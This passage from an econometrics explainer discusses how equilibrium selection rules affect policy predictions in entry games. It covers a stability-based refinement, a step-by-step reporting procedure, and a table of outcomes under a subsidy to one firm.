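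Suppose two sets of nuisance values fit the data equally well and imply the same effect of competition. The first implies that 10% of markets will be contested after the policy, and the second implies 4%. The refinement keeps only the second. Switching the selection rule from a fair coin to "always firm 1" would then change the prediction by two percentage points instead of five.

The true value of M might still be 10%, because stable predictions don't make a parameter value more likely to be true. By choosing the smallest M, a researcher may therefore understate how much selection matters. Canen and Song call the assumption that the true parameters survive the refinement the "LRR Hypothesis", and warn that the size of the refined set does not measure what the data reveal.

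Their illustration with American wage data shows how much the criterion can narrow a prediction. The example resembles a game with several equilibria in that the researcher does not know which of two wage equations applies to each worker. With the highest 5% of wages hidden, the data were consistent with a return to a year of college anywhere from about zero to nearly 25%, the highest value the study considered. Applying the criterion, which is a preference for stable predictions, narrowed the range to between 3% and 11% without adding any information about wages.

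In a simulation where the refinement excluded the true parameters, the refined predictions still varied less than those from the full set, but some predictions from the full set were closer to the truth. The refinement is therefore more useful alongside the full range of predictions than in place of it.

### A procedure for reporting predictions

An analyst can avoid choosing a single rule and instead report how much depends on the choice:

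1. Find the payoff parameters that fit the data, without assuming a selection rule.
2. For each of them, find all the equilibria after the policy. Check first whether a theorem guarantees that there is only one. If not, start the solver from many points, including some that treat the firms differently.
3. Calculate how many markets have several equilibria. If M times the largest gap between equilibria is too small to affect the decision, the analyst can stop here.
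4. Otherwise, calculate each outcome under the most and least favourable selection rules, and under the rule that would apply if selection stayed the same.
5. Report which conclusions hold in every case. For the others, report how far selection would have to change to reverse them.

The results below are for the subsidy of 0.2 to firm 1 and use only the payoffs in pairs A and B. A full analysis would cover every set of payoffs that fits the data, as Kline and Tamer's prediction sets do.

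| Outcome | Now | If selection stays the same | Under any selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firm in the market | 6% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Both firms in the market | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| Firm 1 active | 50% | 70% | 58–75% |
| Firm 2 active | 59% | 53–55% | 50–65% |
| Firm 1 alone | 35% | 45% | 33–50% |

For both pairs, the subsidy reduces the number of empty markets, increases competition and makes firm 1 more active, whatever the selection rule. Whether firm 2 becomes less active depends on the selection rule.

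So does the share of markets that firm 1 has to itself, but only with the payoffs in pair B. That share is then 33% plus 12% times the fraction of contested markets that firm 1 wins. Firm 1 now wins all of them, and the share would fall below today's 35% only if it won less than a sixth. A regulator can judge whether such a drop is plausible more easily than whether "invariance holds".

Sometimes the range of predictions is too wide to support a useful conclusion. When Koh used Bayes correlated equilibrium to predict how a policy would affect McDonald's and Burger King, the range for Burger King's probability of entry was too wide to be informative. In such cases, the analyst should report that the answer depends on further assumptions about selection or about what the firms know.
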